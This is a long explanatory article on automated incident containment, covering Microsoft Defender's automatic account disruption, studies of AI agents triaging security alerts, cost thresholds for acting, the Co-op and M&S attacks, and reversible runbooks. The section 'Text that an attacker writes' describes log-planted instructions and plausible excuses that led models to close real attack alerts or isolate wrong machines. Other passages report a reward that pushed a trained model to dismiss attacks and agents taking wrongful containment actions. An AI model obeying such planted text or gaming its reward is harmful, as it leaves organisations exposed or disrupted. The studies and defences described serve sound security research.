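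Microsoft marks such incidents in Defender with a tag and a yellow banner and lists every automatic action. This helps an analyst using Defender, but not a network engineer who sees failed logins elsewhere or a help desk with thirty callers. A security team can send a record of each automatic action, including the time and the affected accounts, to the tools these people use. It shouldn't make its detectors ignore all failures near a contained machine, because a real intruder could hide among them.

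### An attacker who triggers the containment

An attacker can also set off containment on purpose. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes this as a separate kind of attack, in which the attacker makes a network look so clearly compromised that its defensive software locks out legitimate users.

To test the idea, Enriquez built a small company network with 18 user accounts, partly on local servers and partly in the cloud. He simulated an intruder working by hand through several of the accounts until Defender's confidence level was high enough to trigger a response. Defender disabled all 18 accounts in the local directory, including the domain administrator's, so nobody could get into the domain any more.

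The arithmetic for independent errors doesn't apply here. Microsoft measures precision on the attacks its customers experience, and most attackers try to avoid detection. A detector can be right about those attacks 99 per cent of the time and still do what an attacker wants when that attacker triggers it deliberately. Enriquez argues that such systems act once a confidence threshold is met and don't consistently account for the effects on the whole organisation. Even a simple limit on how many accounts the software may disable at once would have left someone able to log in.

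The experiment shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't measure how likely it is. It tested one product in one laboratory with 18 accounts, while a real company may have thousands, as well as exceptions its administrators have set up. SANS lists such studies under *Cybersecurity Research Papers*, which it describes as work by master's students, guided and reviewed by their instructors. CSO Online presents the paper as a warning about Defender's new automatic isolation of computers, but the experiment was about disabling accounts.

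Prinos and Brush saw a very different result from the same product in the same month. Their testing tool used many accounts, including administrators', but Defender contained essentially only the one the tool had first entered through. Containing an account is milder than disabling it, and the two networks and attacks differed, so neither result disproves the other. Together they suggest that the response depends heavily on details a customer can't see.

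An intruder who already controls several accounts may also have more profitable options than a lockout, such as stealing data or encrypting files. The lockout is most dangerous when it keeps defenders out during one of these attacks. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at SANS, told CSO Online that if a company left the features unconfigured, attackers could delay the response by disrupting administrators' accounts. He also said the features matter most to organisations with small security teams, which are probably the least likely to have time to configure them.

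A Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should leave automatic attack disruption on. The company said opting out "materially increases risk" because a few more minutes can make a big difference in a multistage attack. The spokesperson added that administrators can set the level of automation for groups of devices, exclude particular users, devices or network addresses, and reverse any automatic action at any time. *Preview*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, describes two kinds of exclusion for the isolation feature. One keeps chosen programs and destinations reachable on an isolated computer, and the other exempts a computer from automatic isolation.

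Microsoft is right that most companies would be worse off if they switched the feature off because of one laboratory test. Its promise that actions can be reversed is less reassuring, because someone has to be able to log in to reverse them. The exclusions could solve this, but Microsoft advises against them in its documentation, saying they weaken the protection, while its spokesperson recommended using them selectively.

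The sensible exception for the distributor is one emergency administrator account that Defender isn't allowed to contain automatically. Defender couldn't contain that account if an attacker obtained it, so nobody should use it for daily work. The distributor can keep the account's password in a safe and set up an alert that telephones the owner whenever anyone logs in to it.

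## How AI agents choose containment in tests

An AI agent reads an alert as text and chooses among several tools, so its mistakes may differ from those of Defender's detectors. Researchers have measured agents' choices mainly in simulations, where a wrong isolation harms nobody.

### Faster containment of fewer attacks

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared how people and a language model responded to the same attacks. Canale simulated a company with 200 employees, 343 devices and about 415,000 logged events a day, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The simulation mixed 73 attacks with harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage. Detectors raised 114 alerts over a day and a half. These covered 39 of the attacks, so neither the people nor the model could contain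 the other 34.

In one version, a person reviewed every alert after a realistic delay. In the other, the model classified each alert first. Software immediately isolated the affected machine or account if the model classified the activity as malicious with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, and closed the alert if the model classified the activity as harmless. All other alerts went to a person.

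| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts first |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Alerts a person reviews each day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic containment actions each day | None | 16, of which 2 hit harmless activity |

The model contained fewer attacks because it could also close alerts. When Canale had two of Google's Gemini models sort the same alerts, each closed about 90 per cent of the false positives. But one also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks, and the other did so for 17, which removed those attacks from the analysts' queue. The two medians also cover different sets of attacks, so the model didn't necessarily save twenty minutes on any particular attack.

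A company could let the model isolate machines but not close alerts, and send all remaining alerts to a person. That should keep most of the fast containments and miss far fewer attacks, but people would have to review perhaps 60 alerts a day instead of 6. Canale didn't test this arrangement.

Canale tested a stricter threshold, which required the model to have a confidence of 0.95 before acting. The model took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful, so the share of wrongful actions fell only from about 12 to 9 per cent. Raising the threshold helps little if the model's stated confidence is a poor predictor of whether it is right. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18.

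Training can also push a model towards closing alerts. Canale trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward of +1 for closing a false positive and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to a person earned +0.5, and sending a false positive earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it to a person earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore pays whenever

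1 − 2*p* > 0.5*p*, or *p* < 0.4.

Under this reward, the model does best by closing an alert that has a one in three chance of being an attack. Before this training, the model closed 36 per cent of the alerts about attack types it had never seen. Afterwards, it closed between 43 and 86 per cent of them across six training runs. Canale suggests that the reward caused the increase but couldn't confirm it. A penalty five times as large for closing alerts about real attacks helped in one run but not in another.

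All these results come from one author's simulation. Canale gives the simulated reviewers a delay but doesn't mention them making mistakes. Real analysts with 76 alerts a day would probably close alerts about some real attacks too, so the gap between 32 and 17 may be too large.

### Acting without checking

Language models can also apply too much containment. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four models 40 simulated incidents each. In every incident, an attacker sends a fraudulent email, uses a stolen password, moves to other machines, reaches valuable data and tries to copy it out. The attack continues while the agent works. The agent has up to 15 steps, in which it can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a computer, block an internet domain, reset a user's account and submit a report. Barnes scored containment by what the agent did, not by what it claimed in its report.

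| Model | Incidents in which it contained anything | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Wrong action when it acted at all | Actions taken after checking trusted evidence about the target | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
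| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |

According to Barnes, every model that acted identified the real threat. But the models also took containment actions against harmless machines, domains or accounts, about four for every ten correct actions. In the distributor's office, such an agent might isolate the infected laptop and then reset the accounts of two colleagues who had received the same email.

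Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most restrained of the four, but it seems mostly to have acted less often. It contained nothing in 15 of the 40 incidents, and when it did act, it made a mistake about as often as the others (see the middle column, which divides the second figure by the first). Each figure in that column is based on only 25 to 40 incidents, so all the differences could be chance.

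Acting later didn't improve the choice of targets either. GPT-5.2 first acted at about the fourth step and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about the eleventh, yet their ratios of wrong to correct actions were almost identical. An agent may spend the extra steps reading about the attack in general without checking the machine it is about to isolate. The fifth column supports this explanation, since three of the four models took most of their actions without such a check.

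The benchmark's score doesn't reward restraint much. A correct containment action earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, up to a limit, while missing an attack carries no penalty. Ignoring a small penalty for each step, an action raises the score on average if its target has more than a one in three chance of being correct. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest total score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest. Barnes warns against using the total alone to decide whether to deploy a model. In a preliminary experiment, a small model trained on the score took at least one wrong action in 70 per cent of incidents.

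Canale's models dismissed too many attacks, and Barnes's contained too much. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Canale asked for a verdict on alerts that were often false and warned the model that legitimate activity often looks suspicious. Barnes gave the agent a real incident every time, along with a list of all the containment tools and examples of their use. A company therefore has to test an agent with the same instructions, tools and mix of alerts it will have when deployed.

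### What counts as a good response

An agent can also identify the attack correctly but choose a needlessly disruptive response because its objective doesn't account for disruption. Two research systems that plan a whole response have this weakness.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, describe recovery as six conditions. Responders have to contain the attack, establish its extent, preserve evidence, remove the attacker, protect the systems against a repeat, and restore services. A small language model suggests three possible actions and simulates what might follow each. The planner then picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery time,

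*T* = the first step at which all six conditions hold.

*T* counts steps, not hours of lost work. Restoring services is one of the conditions, but it counts the same whether users lost access to a printer or the whole stock database. In the evaluation, Hammar and colleagues counted an action twice if it included unnecessary steps. That discourages needless isolation a little, but isolating the login server by mistake adds no more to *T* than isolating a spare laptop.

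The researchers tested the planner on logs from 25 published incidents and five false positives. It needed 13.46 steps on average, compared with 16.21 for Gemini 2.5, the best of three much larger models. This is good evidence that the planner wastes fewer steps, but it doesn't show that its plans disrupt the business less. The researchers recommend that a person check most actions before anyone carries them out.

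Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, developed the design further. Their agent also predicts the next alerts, and if the real ones differ, it revises its theory of the attack. Its objective is the total time cost of the actions,

*J* = Σ *c*(*s*, *a*),

where *c* is the number of minutes that action *a* takes in situation *s*. Isolating a computer looks very cheap by this measure, because the command takes seconds and the hours that the computer then spends offline don't count.

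Gao and colleagues tell the model in its prompt to minimise unnecessary disruption. This may improve the actions it suggests, but the planner then chooses between those actions by time alone. They also tell the model that a condition can change only from unmet to met. In the planner's simulation, isolating a server can therefore never take down a restored service.

The tests counted every action as one unit of time, whatever it was. They counted one more unit for a step that GPT-5.2 judged superfluous, and 20 for a plan that failed to restore the system. The researchers report that their agent recovered systems 23 per cent faster than the larger models they compared it with, and they call for more realistic time values in future work.

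Suppose malware has infected three warehouse scanners at the distributor. A planner that minimizes the number of steps would quarantine the warehouse segment in one step instead of isolating the scanners in three, even though the quarantine cuts the order desk and the haulier off from the stock database. A better objective would be *J* + λ*D*, where *D* measures the disruption and λ sets how much extra recovery time the company would accept to avoid it. The dependency map in the previous section could be used to estimate part of *D*.

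The 2026 planner is also slow. It takes about 20 minutes on one powerful graphics processor to plan five actions, or roughly four minutes per action, whereas Defender's whole response at QNET took 128 seconds.

The CAGE challenges, a series of public tests for software that defends simulated networks, do put a price on disruption. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists the penalties in the second challenge, CAGE 2:

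| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| An attacker controls a user's computer for one turn | 0.1 |
| An attacker controls a server for one turn | 1 |
| An attacker disrupts the operational server for one turn | 10 |
| The defender restores a computer | 1 |

Restoring a computer carries the same penalty as leaving a user's computer in the attacker's hands for ten turns. The defender should therefore restore it only if the attacker would otherwise stay longer than that or might reach a server. This scoring is closer to a real decision than counting steps, although the penalty is the same for every machine.

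*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) placed language models in CAGE 4, which simulates ordinary users as well as attackers. A defender loses points when users can't work, whether an attacker caused the outage or the defender did by blocking a network or restoring a computer. A model that isolates everything would therefore score poorly.

Scores in the CAGE 4 challenge are hard to compare. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of the challenge, reports that the simulator silently drops any order that arrives while a defender is still carrying out the last one. A defender may therefore try to block a connection, fail, and get no sign of the failure. The official evaluation script also doesn't control the defender's random choices, so the score can vary by tens or hundreds of points from one episode to the next. For one defender, this randomness accounted for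 at least 89 per cent of the variance in its results. A language model's small lead over another defender may be due to chance unless the researchers repeated the test many times.

### Text that an attacker writes

An agent has to read text that comes from attackers. An intruder can choose a file's name, type a reason into a request for emergency access, or change the label a browser sends to identify itself to a website, and all of this ends up in the logs. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, so the intruder's words can affect its decision even if the prompt marks them as untrusted.

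Text added to logs can stop an agent from acting. Canale first added crude commands, such as an instruction to classify the activity as harmless. These rarely worked. One Gemini model closed a single case because of them, and the newer Gemini 4 closed none.

Plausible excuses worked better. Canale had another language model write a short explanation into fields that the simulated intruder controlled, look only at the verdict, and try again. The first Gemini model closed 19 of 46 attacks without an excuse. Of the other 27, it closed 22 per cent after the first excuse and 56 per cent within eight attempts. Gemini 4 was harder to fool, closing 4 of 28 attacks without an excuse and 17 per cent of the rest within four attempts.

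The successful excuses described the activity as approved maintenance or a routine test, as an innocent employee might, and contained no commands. Telling a model to treat log text only as data can't prevent this, because a false explanation is also data and can still affect the verdict. The attacker in the test could see the verdict, while a real intruder would normally have to infer it from not being cut off. Repeated attempts would also be risky, since more than 80 per cent of those in the test led the model to classify the activity as malicious.

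Planted text can also make an agent act against the wrong target. Barnes included such text in every scenario and counted a violation if the agent's command used a name that appeared only in that text, for example by isolating a computer that only the attacker had mentioned. Obvious planted commands succeeded in at most 7 per cent of incidents, complex or multilingual ones in at most 10 per cent, and text that fitted the situation in 15 to 25 per cent, depending on the model.

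An intruder could use this to make a company cut off its own server. In Enriquez's experiment, a simulated intruder had to work through several accounts before Defender disabled all 18. If an agent accepts log entries without checking them, a few well-placed ones might be enough to trigger containment. They might also draw attention away from the machine the intruder is using.

### Checking the agent's choice with fixed rules

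One possible defence is to treat the agent's choice as a proposal and check it with ordinary software that log text cannot manipulate. Addington's February 2026 workshop paper, *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, describes such a system, called Agent-Lock. The agent fills in a form with the action, target, evidence and, as in Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system, a way to roll the action back. Fixed rules then allow the action, block it or send it to a person.

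The rules use records that the agent can't change, including how important each machine is, who owns it, and when maintenance takes place. They always block disruptive actions against the most critical machines, such as domain controllers, and treat any machine missing from the inventory as critical. Each log field has a trust score, and a high-impact action needs evidence from a sufficiently trusted source, so an accusation in a field that outsiders can write to isn't enough. The checks added an average of 54 milliseconds to the two to five seconds that the model needed to answer.

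Addington tested the system with GPT-4, an older model, on 50 synthetic cases, running each one five times. Twenty cases involved real threats, fifteen unusual but harmless activity, ten planted instructions, and five forged logs that implicated the company's own machines.

| | Agent alone | With Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats: correct action carried out | 98% | 94% |
| Harmless activity: wrong or destructive action carried out | 14% | 0% |
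| Planted instructions and forged logs: wrong or destructive action carried out | 22% | 0% |

The rules stopped every harmful action, but Addington reports that they also blocked 6 per cent of valid ones. A company would probably accept this if a person reviewed the blocked actions soon afterwards, because an attack continues while a correct isolation is delayed.

The zeros are less certain than they look, because running one case five times provides less evidence than running five different cases. If fifteen different cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The test also covered only single actions, although Agent-Lock has further rules for sequences, such as keeping monitoring systems reachable. Addington plans to test long sequences and outdated inventories later.

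Checking where the evidence came from seems to matter most against planted instructions. None of the ten planted instructions succeeded when the agent made this check, and eight succeeded when it didn't. Eight is oddly high, because the agent without any rules failed in only 22 per cent of runs on planted instructions and forged logs together. The paper doesn't reconcile the two results, so eight out of ten is a doubtful estimate of how much the check helps.

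Agent-Lock examines the actions that an agent proposes, so it has nothing to examine if an excuse in the logs persuades the agent not to act. Canale tested a rule meant to prevent this failure to act. Detectors give each alert a risk score, and alerts with a score of 0.9 or more go straight to a person, bypassing the model. The model can close other alerts only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9.

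In three simulated worlds, a rule sent 102 of the 127 detected attacks to analysts regardless of what the model decided, and Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25. In three new worlds, it missed four. The rule works only for attacks that the detectors notice, and this system detected just 14 of 81 attacks of types that nobody had tuned its detection rules for. An agent with authority to act needs checks on both what it does and what it dismisses.

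### From simulations to live networks

Canale's simulated company faces about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real firm with 200 employees. Of the model's 16 daily actions, 14 were correct because there were so many attacks to find. If there were only one attack a day and the harmless activity stayed the same, the model would take about 0.3 correct actions a day and still take 2 wrong ones, so seven out of eight isolations would hit harmless activity.

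Real logs are also less complete than simulated ones. Canale's simulation records every part of the company and normally links each event to the right person and device. When Canale ran the detectors on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the detectors found the planned test attacks only once within the limit on false positives. Vallabhaneni and colleagues reported finding 87 per cent of attacks in login records from the same laboratory. The two studies used different methods and counted different things, but the size of the gap shows that a detection rate means little unless the test conditions are also known.

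The realism of a test may change how readily a model acts. While developing the benchmark, Barnes noticed that models took less containment action when the logs and emails lacked realistic details about their origin. An agent that seems cautious in a crude simulation could therefore act more aggressively on a live network.

None of these tests measures how a wrong isolation affects people. A simulator can subtract a point for an isolated computer, but it does not model a half-finished order, a second copy of the stock database or a haulier who refuses to reconnect. The distributor could learn more by running an agent in audit mode on its real alerts for a few months. Staff could then check each proposed action against what the machine was doing at the time to see how often the agent is wrong on that network. The order clerk and the warehouse manager could estimate the harm each mistake would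 have caused.

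## When acting at once is worth the risk

The tests measured how often agents choose the wrong action. A company deciding whether to let software act alone also needs to know how much harm a wrong action would do, and how much harm could result from waiting for a person to review the alert.

### A threshold for acting first

Suppose an alert reaches the food distributor at three in the morning. The software can contain the threat immediately or wait for an analyst. Four quantities matter:

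- *p* is the chance that the alert is true.
- *L* is the extra loss from waiting if it is true.
- *D* is the disruption until release if it is false.
- *R* is the loss that remains after release, such as conflicting records or a partner who won't reconnect.

Waiting costs *pL* on average, and acting first costs (1 − *p*)(*D* + *R*). Acting first is therefore better when

*p* > (*D* + *R*) / (*L* + *D* + *R*).

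The figures below are invented.

| Action | *L* | *D* + *R* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the clerk's laptop | €50,000 | €500 | About 1% |
| Isolate the stock database | €200,000 | €100,000 | About 33% |
| Block the haulier | €100,000 | €900,000 | 90% |

The threshold for isolating the laptop is low because a false alarm wastes little more than a morning's work, while an intruder on the laptop might reach the login server. Wrongly blocking the haulier leaves shops without food and may take days to repair, so the software has to be right nine times out of ten.

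A detector's precision gives a rough value for *p*. The login policy that Vallabhaneni and colleagues trained had a precision of 0.91, which would clear all three thresholds, though it would only just clear the haulier's. But precision is lower on a network where attacks are rare. If it fell to 0.5, the software could still isolate the laptop or the database, but it shouldn't block the haulier.

The formula assumes that the analyst then decides correctly. An analyst who dismisses a real alert leaves the attacker inside much longer than *L* allows for, which favours acting first. But the same analyst might also release an infected laptop too early, in which case acting first gains little.

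The formula also assumes that containment prevents all of *L*. If isolation prevents only half, because the malware is already running on the laptop, the threshold doubles to about 2 per cent. The formula leaves out the cost of containing a real attack because it assumes the analyst would order the same containment later. If the analyst would have chosen something milder, acting first costs more than the formula shows.

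Finally, the formula compares average losses in money. If losing €900,000 would bankrupt the distributor, it should be more than 90 per cent certain before it blocks the haulier. And a hospital can't sensibly put a price on losing access to its patients' treatment plans.

A low threshold can also fail when there are many alerts. Suppose a larger firm gets 200 laptop alerts in a day, each with a 2 per cent chance of being true. Isolating all 200 saves €200,000 by preventing four attacks, but isolating the 196 harmless laptops costs €98,000, at €500 each. This is worthwhile only if somebody releases the harmless laptops promptly. If a help desk queue triples the cost of each mistake, the total cost rises to €294,000, and the firm would have done better to wait.

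### Narrower actions and quicker releases

The distributor can lower the threshold by choosing a response that costs less if it is a mistake. Suppose that refusing only the haulier's requests for the customer list prevents €80,000 of the €100,000 loss, and that doing so by mistake costs €20,000. The threshold then falls from 90 to 20 per cent. The full block is better than this narrow one only if *p* is above about 98 per cent, because it prevents only €20,000 more in losses but costs €880,000 more if it is a mistake.

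Security companies also sell products that take narrower actions on laptops. Palo Alto Networks' *Precision Privilege Containment in the Era of High-Velocity Adversaries* (2026), a white paper promoting one such product, argues that analysts hesitate to isolate a machine when its user's work is valuable, and that the delay gives the attacker more time. The product stops programs on the laptop from gaining administrator rights and, at its stricter setting, blocks programs downloaded from the internet. The user can keep doing ordinary work, but the laptop stays on the network, so an intruder may still be able to read whatever the user can. The white paper gives no test results.

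Ending the action sooner also lowers the threshold, because *R* grows while the action lasts, often faster than *D*. In this invented example, isolating the stock database costs €10,000 an hour in disruption, and *L* is still €200,000.

| Release after | *D* | *R* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | €10,000 | €5,000 | 7% |
| 4 hours | €40,000 | €60,000 | 33% |
| 8 hours | €80,000 | €220,000 | 60% |

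In the first hour, staff can write orders on paper and enter them later. After four hours, a lorry has left without its goods and the two copies of the database no longer match. After eight hours, some shops have bought their food elsewhere. But *R* doesn't always start small. GitHub's databases diverged within 43 seconds, and a partner may lose trust as soon as it notices a block.

An analyst who can look within ten minutes reduces *L*, because the attacker has less time, but can also release a wrongly isolated machine just as quickly, which reduces *D* and *R*. Having staff on duty therefore doesn't in itself favour waiting. The choice depends on whether the attack or the containment would do more damage in those ten minutes.

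### How fast intruders move

The case for acting first is strongest when intruders move quickly. Most of the 2026 figures on their speed come from companies that sell protection against them.

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells EDR software, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer to another, 65 per cent faster than in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents that the company's response team investigated. In the fastest quarter of intrusions, attackers began stealing data within 72 minutes of getting in, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier.

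Defender isolated the QNET computer in 128 seconds, but the people in Canale's simulation took a median of 28.7 minutes to contain an attack. By then, the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data would be about to reach a second machine. Once the intruder did, isolating the clerk's laptop would no longer be enough, and the distributor might have to quarantine the whole warehouse segment. Acting early on weak evidence can spare a company a much more disruptive action later.

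Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Nobody can take back customer data once an intruder has copied it. *M-Trends 2026*, an annual summary from Google's incident-response company Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), describes ransomware groups that destroy backups and attack the systems that handle logins and host virtual servers. The distributor can release a laptop it isolated by mistake, but it can't restore its data from backups that an intruder has destroyed.

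In some attacks, one group breaks in and hands its access to another. The same summary reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now often installs the second group's malware straight away. However, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this pattern appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations. The second group still has to use its access before it does any damage. Kutscher recommends treating routine malware alerts as urgent, since one may be the only warning before the second group starts work.

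Waiting another half hour matters a great deal if an alert means that an intruder has just started encrypting files, but little if a spy has been reading mail for four months. Many intrusions are slow. Mandiant's median dwell time, the time an attacker is inside before anyone notices, rose from 11 to 14 days, and it was 122 days in espionage cases.

SANS, which sells security training, describes an attack by an AI agent on an AI company in July 2026. The agent issued about 20,000 commands. It explored quietly for three days and launched its full attack on the fourth. Detectors raised alerts over a weekend but rated them too low in severity to notify anyone on call. Automatic containment might have helped, but only if it acted on alerts that the company's own system had rated as minor. From its own analysis of other organisations' research, SANS also estimates that AI attackers gain privileges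 and move between machines about 47 times as fast as people, though these steps are only part of an attack.

These figures are good evidence that a half-hour review can be too slow to confine an intruder to one machine, but none of them gives *L* for a particular company. Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks mostly see attacks serious enough for a customer to call them in, and CrowdStrike's average doesn't show how many intruders took hours.

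### Ten minutes before the ransomware

In March 2026, Microsoft described an attack on an educational institution with more than two thousand devices. The attacker already controlled an administrator's account, and on the second day obtained more accounts and began moving between machines. Defender contained five accounts, which blocked thousands of attempts to log in or gain access, but the attacker still had others.

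On the fifth day, the attacker tried to switch off Defender's protections through Group Policy, the Windows feature that administrators use to send settings to many computers at once. Defender detected this and temporarily stopped devices from accepting new policies. About ten minutes later, the attacker used Group Policy to distribute ransomware but encrypted no machines that way. The attacker also sent ransomware directly over the network and encrypted a small number of machines. Microsoft says about 97 per cent of the devices the attacker tried to encrypt were safe.

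A person would probably have needed more than ten minutes to notice the alert, understand it and block new policies on hundreds of devices. The pause also caused very little disruption, because people could keep working and only new settings had to wait. Because *L* was so large and *D* + *R* so small, even a doubtful alert would have justified the pause.

Like QNET, this is a single case that Microsoft chose, so it doesn't show how often such pauses are mistaken. The pause protected only about 85 per cent of devices from the policy that switched off Defender, and the attacker still had working accounts three days after Defender first intervened. Microsoft doesn't explain what the institution's staff did in that time. Fast containment slowed the attacker, but somebody still had to find and close the remaining accounts.

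### Co-op and Marks & Spencer

In April 2025, attackers broke into two British retailers within about a week of each other. In both cases they got in by impersonating someone, and the company shut down some of its systems in response. Executives from both companies answered questions from members of parliament that July.

Co-op cut off more of its network as it learned more, according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

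| Date | Reason | What Co-op cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | An employee's account behaved maliciously | Some of that account's activities, automatically and within minutes |
| Next 12 to 24 hours | The attackers kept trying | More accounts |
| 27 April | To keep the attackers out | VPN and other remote access |
| 1 to 2 May | Software inside the network tried to contact an attacker's website | All communication in one network zone |

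Before the last step, Co-op was blocking the hostile addresses it knew, but it was watching 4,000 connections to websites a minute and couldn't be sure it recognised every hostile one. It kept the zone closed for about a week while it rebuilt around 40 key systems, and restored service after about 14 days. The attackers never managed to deploy ransomware, but they had already copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth. Shops, payments and online sales continued, but warehouses went back to manual processes and the legal services business stopped taking new clients.

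At Marks & Spencer (M&S), the attackers got in on 17 April and the company noticed two days later. Its chairman told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that its mix of old and new systems made the network harder to divide into compartments. M&S shut systems down to protect them and had difficulty restoring them safely. Its shops stayed open, but stopping online sales cost it about £10 million in profit a week. In July, the company expected to be restoring or replacing some background systems until October or November.

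M&S told the committee that it expected to lose £300 million in profit before insurance and other savings. M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) reports that adjusted profit fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million, even with £100 million from insurers. Adjusted profit excludes a further £131.3 million in costs related to the attack. A year later, M&S still reported some effect on the availability of its clothing.

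Co-op (2026) estimates that restricting its own systems reduced its revenue by £285 million and its profit by £107 million. Some shoppers also changed their habits during the disruption, which affected Co-op's food shops for the rest of the year. Co-op lists this effect separately from the direct cost, so the full loss is probably higher. Lost customers are part of *R*, because reconnecting a system doesn't bring them back.

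Co-op lost less than M&S, but comparing two companies can't show why. M&S sells a third of its clothing and home goods online, its attackers had two days before anyone noticed, and its network was harder to divide. The losses also measure different things. Co-op's £107 million is the cost of containing a real attack, and nobody knows what ransomware would have cost it. Early detection and a divided network probably helped Co-op, because they let it begin with small actions. Only the first of these was clearly automatic. People decided on the wider shutdowns over the following week, when they knew more.

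### Acting as evidence accumulates

The threshold formula uses a single value of *p*, but *p* changes with every new piece of evidence. Researchers have studied this as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone must decide when to stop watching and act. A common example is choosing when to sell something while its price keeps changing.

*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proves that, in a simple intrusion model, one of the best strategies is to act once the chance of an intrusion passes a fixed threshold. The defender calculates that chance from the whole history of alerts and login attempts, so several weak signs together can justify acting even if none would alone.

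Suppose an alert gives a 10 per cent chance that an intruder is in the distributor's stock database. That is below the threshold of 33 per cent, so the software keeps watching. A minute later, the database starts sending data to an unknown address. Such a transfer is six times as likely during an attack as on a normal day, so the odds of an attack rise from 1:9 to 6:9. That makes *p* 40 per cent, and the software should act. If it had found a scheduled backup instead, *p* would have fallen and the database would have stayed online. Software can often collect such evidence in seconds, so it doesn't always have to choose between acting on the first alert and waiting for a person.

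*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) extends the idea to several actions in a fixed order. An early action might revoke users' digital certificates, and the last blocks all outside access, which stops both the intruder and the service. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each number of actions the defender has left. Co-op's response followed a similar pattern, although people made most of the decisions and nobody calculated a threshold. But the attacker in Hammar and Stadler's model follows a fixed sequence of steps. A real intruder who suspects software is adding up the evidence may slow down to stay below the threshold.

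Waiting for more certainty doesn't always take long. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) simulates a 100-second attack and updates the probability of an intrusion every second. Doubling the threshold at which the software isolated the network, from about 18 per cent to 36 per cent, delayed isolation from 15 seconds to 20. But the simulated attack kept producing evidence, which a careful intruder would try to avoid.

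The paper also calculates its threshold differently, dividing the cost of isolation by the expected loss. This method counts the cost of isolation even when the attack is real, which makes sense if nobody would otherwise have contained the attack. By that rule, the distributor would need to be 50 per cent certain of an attack to isolate the stock database, and blocking the haulier would never be worthwhile.

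Evidence can also go out of date while the software waits. *Gather or Act?* (2026) considers an industrial plant in which some incidents force a protective shutdown after a time that the defender doesn't know. Its software ignores evidence that has expired or that its source has withdrawn, and rechecks the rest just before acting. The distributor's cold store has a similar deadline. If an intruder has switched off the cooling, waiting does almost no harm while the food is still cold, but the distributor loses the whole stock once it gets too warm.

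## Building containment that can be undone

The thresholds for acting first assume that somebody can end a mistaken action quickly, and this depends mostly on preparation. A release works properly only if the food distributor's security team knows what the old setting was, can still reach the device, and doesn't wipe out what other people have changed since. The team can follow the same eight steps each time:

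1. Record the present state.
2. Write the command that reverses the action.
3. Test the effect on a model of the network.
4. Act as narrowly as possible.
5. Set an expiry.
6. Confirm that the block works and that nothing else has broken.
7. Release the block.
8. Check that service has returned.

Software can carry out most of these steps. Network engineers have used some of them for years, while others exist mainly as designs.

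### Recording the state and writing the way back

Suppose the distributor runs its API on a server in AWS's cloud, and an alert suggests that an intruder has reached it. An analyst in a hurry might replace the server's security groups with an empty one and later find that nobody remembers the old ones. Recording the original groups first prevents this. The record should also include what the team will need to check afterwards, such as the last confirmed order and the jobs due in the next few hours. It should be stored somewhere else, because the team won't be able to reach it on the server after cutting the server off.

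A contain-and-restore runbook pairs every change with the step that reverses it. The team writes both halves before it needs either.

| Contain | Restore |
|---|---|
| Save the list of the server's security groups somewhere else | Read the list and check that those groups still exist |
| Replace them with an empty quarantine group | Check that the server still has only the quarantine group, then put the old groups back |
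| Pause the job that sends load lists to the haulier | Restart the job and send any lists that are due |
| Label the server with the time, the reason and an owner | Remove the label |

On AWS, an intruder's open connection can survive a change of security groups, so a full runbook would also add a network ACL and later remove it. The team can test the runbook by isolating and restoring a spare server, then comparing its settings before and after.

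Some products include a way to undo the containment they apply. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that, after dealing with the risk and finishing the investigation, an analyst can select a contained computer and release it, or select a suspended account and enable it. This reverses only what Defender did. If a network engineer also added a firewall rule by hand, the runbook has to list that rule separately.

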